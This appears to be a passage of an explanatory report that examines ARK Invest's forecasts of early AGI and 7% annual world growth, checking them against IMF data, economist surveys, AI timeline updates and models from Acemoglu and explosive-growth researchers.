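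### AGI forecasts at the end of 2026

Winton's broader point, that people underestimate AI, has held up much better than the curve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

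AI progress was most surprising in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

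These results are relevant to the knowledge and reasoning tests in the Metaculus definition, but they are little help in judging whether a robot can assemble a model car. A system that solves a Millennium problem may still fail that test. Readers interested mainly in office work and research can reasonably give the car test less weight, and if they do, the Metaculus median for AGI may now be too late.

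The AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones of that kind. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace all of an AI company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all expect that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

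That is about the date Winton's curve implies, but it rests on far better evidence. Winton extended a trend in people's opinions about AI, whereas Lifland and colleagues extended trends in AI's contribution to research. They started from an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Still, less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, so the group could also be surprised by slower progress than it now expects.

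However, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself would probably not set off an explosion of progress. Opinions have also changed quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later called them "alien tools" that were shaking up the profession.

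### Winton's later remarks, and AI risk

Winton has since talked more about what AI will do for companies than about when AGI will arrive. His August 2025 interview with RiskReversal Pod covered spending on AI, business use of AI and the future of self-driving cars. He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on whether AGI could be dangerous or hard to control. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very capable AI at about the date his curve implies, think companies are not on track to make it safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause.

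## How does ARK arrive at 7% growth, and how does that compare with other forecasts?

Since January 2024, ARK has forecast world growth of about 7% a year, but the period covered has varied. In Winton's section of Big Ideas 2024, ARK Invest said real growth could rise from 3% to more than 7% "during the next 7 years". A month later, ARK Invest's *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth, And More* (2024) described 7% as the average for the current business cycle, which would be higher than growth in any single year since 1950. In *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, Winton (2026) forecast 7.3%, compared with 3.1% from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, a talk on the same charts, he described 7.3% as the average for the second half of the decade.

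Wood instead describes 7% as the end point, saying in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview* that growth would accelerate "towards the 7% plus range by 2030". In May 2026 she predicted growth of 6%, 7% or 8% "sustainably", according to the Milken Institute transcript.

The difference is large. Average growth of 7.3% from 2026 to 2030 would make the world economy 42% bigger than in 2025. If growth instead climbed in equal steps from 3.1% in 2026 to 7.3% in 2030, the economy would be 29% bigger. At a constant 3.1% it would be 16% bigger. (A local newspaper report, Business Observer's *Big ideas percolate at St. Pete tech events* (2026), gave 7.3% as the total rise by 2030. That would be only 1.4% a year, less than half the current rate.)

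ARK predicted faster growth before it used the 7% figure. Fortune (2023) reported that ARK wrote in Big Ideas 2023 that energy storage and robotics alone could add 30% to real GDP by 2030. Spread over seven or eight years, that would raise annual growth from 3% to between 6% and 7%, before counting any gain from AI.

### The argument from history

Wood argues that technology has raised growth in steps. She says world output grew 0.6% a year in the four centuries before 1900 and 3% a year in the 125 years since, and she credits railroads, electricity, the telephone and the internal combustion engine for the increase. Because that increase was fivefold, she considers it conservative to forecast that growth will rise again by a factor of about two and a half.

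ARK's 2024 newsletter, which gives more detail, measures each period's growth by how long the world economy would take to grow tenfold at that pace. This figure converts easily into a yearly rate.

| Period | Years to grow tenfold | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First thousand years AD | 16,500 | 0.01% |
| To 1500 | 1,600 | 0.14% |
| Enlightenment and first industrial revolution | 720 | 0.3% |
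| Second industrial revolution | 150 | 1.5% |
| Late 20th and early 21st centuries | 65 | 3.6% |
| ARK's forecast to 2030 | About 30 | About 8% |

These figures support the broad claim that growth can change dramatically, but the rise from 0.6% to 3% was gradual. Growth during the second industrial revolution was about half its later rate, so the full rise took most of a century, whereas Winton expects growth to more than double within a few years. Population growth accounted for about 1.3 percentage points of the 3% since 1900. It now contributes less than one point, so reaching 7% would require output per person to grow about 6% a year, compared with a little over 2% today.

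The newsletter's chart depends heavily on its horizontal axis, which shows the number of years left until 2050 on a logarithmic scale. ARK Invest admitted that this scaling was "doing a lot of the work" and that slight changes could move the date of the acceleration. The 2026 chart is logarithmic on both axes, and a straight line on such a chart has this formula:

growth = k ÷ (T − t)^b

Here t is the current year, T is the end date the chart counts down to, and k and b are constants chosen to fit the data. If b is 1, growth doubles each time the remaining period halves. Growth of 3% with 40 years left would become 6% with 20 years left and 12% with 10. When t reaches T, growth becomes infinite.

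ARK used 2050 as its end date in 2024 and 2030 in 2026. Data from ancient history can't show which date is better, because 100,000 BC is almost equally far from both. But in 2026, 2050 is 24 years away and 2030 is only four, so with the same k and b = 1, the line ending in 2030 would give growth six times as high. The curve therefore gives no reason to stop at 7%, and without it, a forecast of any rise in growth needs other evidence.

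### Using GPT-4 to score technologies

Big Ideas 2024 offered a second kind of historical evidence, a chart of how much each wave of technology has added to growth since 1780. The chart covers general purpose technologies, such as steam or electricity, which people use across the economy and make further inventions possible. ARK's analysts used OpenAI's GPT-4 to list these technologies and score the impact of each. They matched the scores to published estimates of economic effect for the few technologies that had them, then used that match to convert the other scores into percentage points of growth.

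This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in the historical record, but a weak way to forecast. GPT-4 had a century of hindsight when scoring electricity, but mostly predictions when scoring programmable biology or smart contracts, many of them from people promoting the technology. ARK's list also divides recent inventions more finely than old ones. Blockchain appears as three entries (cryptocurrencies, smart contracts and digital wallets), while the whole railroad era gets four, including photography and the bicycle. If each entry adds its own impact, finer divisions make the current wave look bigger. The chart adds consumer surplus to GDP growth, so its totals can't be compared directly with a 7% GDP forecast.

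ARK assumed that every technology spreads at the same speed and lowers growth at first, while companies are still investing in it. The history of steam suggests that the wait for faster growth can be long. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian whose work ARK cites, estimated that steam added at most about 0.4 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, and only from the middle of the 19th century, some 80 years after James Watt's patent.

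### Four ways to raise growth

By 2026 Winton was explaining the forecast through four channels, with robotaxis as his example.

1. **More investment.** Companies spend money on data centers, software and vehicles that they might otherwise have kept as cash.
2. **Higher returns.** The new equipment earns more than the old. A robotaxi, for instance, could drive eight times as far in a year as a private car.
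3. **Unpaid work becomes paid.** Americans do driving worth more than $4 trillion a year for themselves, by Winton's estimate, and GDP leaves it out. If they pay for robotaxi rides instead, GDP counts the fares.
4. **Freed time.** Passengers can work during the ride or, as Winton thinks more likely, watch Netflix.

Winton estimates that investment alone could add 1.9 percentage points a year to growth over the next ten years. His forecast is 4.2 points higher than the IMF's, so even if all of the 1.9 points arrive by 2030, the other three channels would have to add the remaining 2.3.

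A rough check is to multiply the extra investment, as a share of GDP, by its yearly return. Wood expects technology investment to rise to 12% of GDP from a level she compares to the early car boom, which reached 3% to 4%. Extra investment of about 8% of GDP would have to return 24% a year to produce 1.9 points of growth. Business investment in rich countries usually returns about 10%. AI chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so much of the spending would soon go toward replacing them.

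Winton's point about idle cash is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that spends its savings on a data center still needs builders, steel and electricity. Unless some of these were unused, other projects must do without them.

### The household robot

Winton's most detailed example is a humanoid robot that does the housework. The average American homeowner pays about $2,600 a year for cleaning, repairs and similar work, he estimates, and does another $65,000 worth without pay. One robot would add about $62,000 a year to GDP:

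| Source | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Price of the robot, spread over five years | $20,000 |
| Cost of running it on jobs the household used to pay for | $3,600 |
| Paid work that the owners do with half of their freed time | $31,000 |
| Cost of running it on jobs that nobody did before | $7,100 |

In his talk, Winton called this a more than 30-fold increase, but $62,000 is 24 times $2,600. The rest of his arithmetic is correct. If 80% of America's 90 million owner-occupied homes had a robot, those 72 million robots would add about $4.5 trillion, or 15% of US GDP. Over five years, that would add nearly three percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 2–3% to 5–6%, as Winton says.

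Half of the gain depends on people taking more paid work. At average American pay of about $36 an hour, each household would have to work roughly 17 extra hours a week to earn the $31,000. Across 72 million homes, that equals more than 30 million full-time jobs, about a fifth of current US employment. Employers would have to create these jobs, at average wages, just as robots became good enough to clean, cook and make repairs. If people spent the time on leisure instead, the robots would add about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth.

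The $20,000 for the robot is also doubtful, because it reflects what a household would be willing to pay. It implies a price of $100,000, but Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, should eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000. ARK's method assumes that such prices fall. A cheaper robot would be better for households, but most of the benefit would then be consumer surplus, which GDP doesn't count.

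Part of the gain would also come from counting existing work in GDP for the first time. When a family that vacuums its own floors buys a robot to do it, GDP rises by the price of the robot, though the floors are no cleaner. Something similar happened in the 20th century, when women took paid jobs and families began buying meals and childcare. The freed time is a real benefit, but the rise in GDP overstates how much more the country produces. Once most homes have a robot, GDP stays higher, but robots stop adding to its growth.

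The example can't explain much of the forecast growth up to 2030 anyway, because Winton expects the wave of investment in humanoid robots to come in the 2030s. Another chart in Big Ideas 2026 suggests that Optimus could reach human-level performance around 2030. The example also covers only the United States, which makes up about 15% of world output in the IMF's growth figures. Three extra percentage points of American growth would therefore add less than half a point to world growth.

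That leaves robotaxis, data centers and software to produce most of the acceleration before 2030. In 2024 ARK Invest said that robotaxis and adaptive robots (which work alongside people) could deliver almost all of the acceleration by themselves, and warned that official statistics might miss the gains from AI software. ARK's growth forecast therefore depends largely on machines on roads and in factories, so progress in chatbots and coding tools is less useful for judging it than one might expect.

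### Growth so far

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) reports that world output grew 3.3% in 2024. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports IMF figures from October 2026 of 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. These rates are below ARK's 7%, so growth in the remaining years would have to make up the difference.

| ARK's forecast | Growth needed each year, 2027–2030 | Growth needed each year, 2028–2030, if the IMF is right about 2027 |
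|---|---|---|
| 7% average, 2024–2030 | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| 7% average, 2026–2030 | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 7.3% average, 2026–2030 | 8.4% | 10.1% |

China grew about 10% a year during its three fastest decades, starting from deep poverty. If 2027 is an ordinary year, the whole world would have to match that pace almost immediately afterward for Winton's 2026 forecast to come true.

The IMF estimates that the wartime closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, reduced global growth in 2026 by only about 0.3 percentage points. The IMF also forecasts higher inflation than ARK's figures imply. Winton's charts show nominal GDP, which includes price rises, growing 9% a year to 2030, so prices could rise only about 1.6% a year if real growth were 7.3%. The IMF expects consumer prices to rise 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027.

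AI investment is already huge, but some figures can overstate its effect on growth. By the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation, reported in Fortune (2025), spending on computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Furman thought the economy would still have grown without this spending, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains that much of the equipment also comes from abroad, and the GDP calculation subtracts imports.

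Furman's later estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), allows for this. He found that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3% in total, or 0.6% with the effect of the stock market boom. ARK expects investment to add more than three times that 0.6% every year. Chip-exporting countries gain some of what America loses through imports, but the IMF still expects the world to grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025.

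Higher returns are even harder to find. US labor productivity has recently grown about 2.5% a year, which could be an early sign of them. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the rise to ordinary swings in the business cycle, such as changes in how intensively firms use their existing capacity. Furman calls the signs of AI productivity gains "debatable and not large".

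### Why other forecasts range from almost nothing to 30% a year

The highest forecasts come from models of explosive growth, in which world output grows by about 30% a year or more. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argued that AI could cause such growth by letting companies build workers as well as machines. Today, companies can build more machines but can't quickly create more workers. If AI can do everything a worker does, that limit disappears. Suppose a $30,000 computer does work worth $60,000 a year. Six months of its output would pay for a second computer, and the two could pay for two more in the next six months. Some of these AI workers would also do research, making the next ones cheaper or better.

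Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but thought high confidence was unjustified because of regulation, physical limits on production and uncertainty about how fast automation would happen. Epoch AI later built a similar feedback loop into a model called GATE, in which spending on computing lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. Users can change the assumptions, such as how much computation full automation requires.

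At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise US GDP by only about 1% over ten years. The core of the estimate is a single multiplication. Acemoglu assumed that companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within a decade, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.7% higher productivity

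Extra investment brings the rise in GDP to about 1%.

Winton's forecast implies that world output in 2030 will be about 22% higher than it would be at the IMF's growth rate. Under Acemoglu's formula, AI and robots would have to take on about 44% of tasks and halve the cost of doing them to produce that gain. Acemoglu took his cost savings from early studies of chatbots, and today's AI agents can do far more, so those inputs now look too low. His estimate also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. But better models alone won't raise the share of tasks from 4.6% to 44% by 2030, because companies have to reorganize around them and much of the world's work is physical.

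The work that AI can't do also limits output when a product needs several kinds of work in fixed proportions. If people still have to do half of the work, output can at most double, even if AI does the rest instantly. In explosive-growth models, AI eventually does nearly all the work, which removes this limit. Winton doesn't assume full automation by 2030, so his forecast can't rely on the same feedback loop.

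Surveyed economists expect something closer to Acemoglu's figure, even though they think AI will improve a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2%. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

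The researchers also asked about a scenario in which AI progressed so rapidly that it surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Experts still expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's summary, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They expected about 10 million fewer Americans to have jobs, while Winton's household-robot example requires tens of millions of additional jobs.

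The economists and the explosive-growth modelers can assume similar AI and still forecast growth rates almost ten times apart. They disagree about how completely AI would replace workers and how quickly businesses would adopt it. The economists may be too cautious, because they made their forecasts before AI's mathematical breakthroughs later in 2026. However, those breakthroughs are not direct evidence of how fast hospitals or building firms will change.

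### Is 7% too low if AGI arrives early?

Winton's Metaculus chart, with its error continuing, points to AGI in about 2027. Suppose AI could then do all knowledge work at almost no cost. ARK's figure of $32 trillion for knowledge workers' pay is about 30% of world output in 2023. If the freed workers moved into the remaining 70% of the economy and were equally productive there, output could rise by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7). The effect on growth depends on how long the change takes:

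| Time for the change to spread | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.6 points |
| 5 years | 7.4 points |
| 10 years | 3.6 points |
| 20 years | 1.8 points |

If the transition takes ten years, its gains plus ordinary growth of about 3% come to almost 7% a year. Early AGI could therefore produce Winton's growth rate, but mostly in the 2030s. For that growth to arrive on his schedule, businesses would have to adopt AI across the world economy within about three years of its arrival, far faster than they adopted electricity or computers.

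The calculation leaves out new inventions and AI's ability to design better robots. If AI also took over most physical work, the fixed 70% would shrink and the feedback loop in the explosive-growth models could begin, making 7% far too low. An AI that merely passed the Metaculus tests might do much less, especially if it cost too much to run everywhere. Winton's figure therefore fits poorly with his own AGI curve, because it is too high for 2026 to 2030 if adoption takes a decade, and probably too low for later years if machines learn to do nearly all work.
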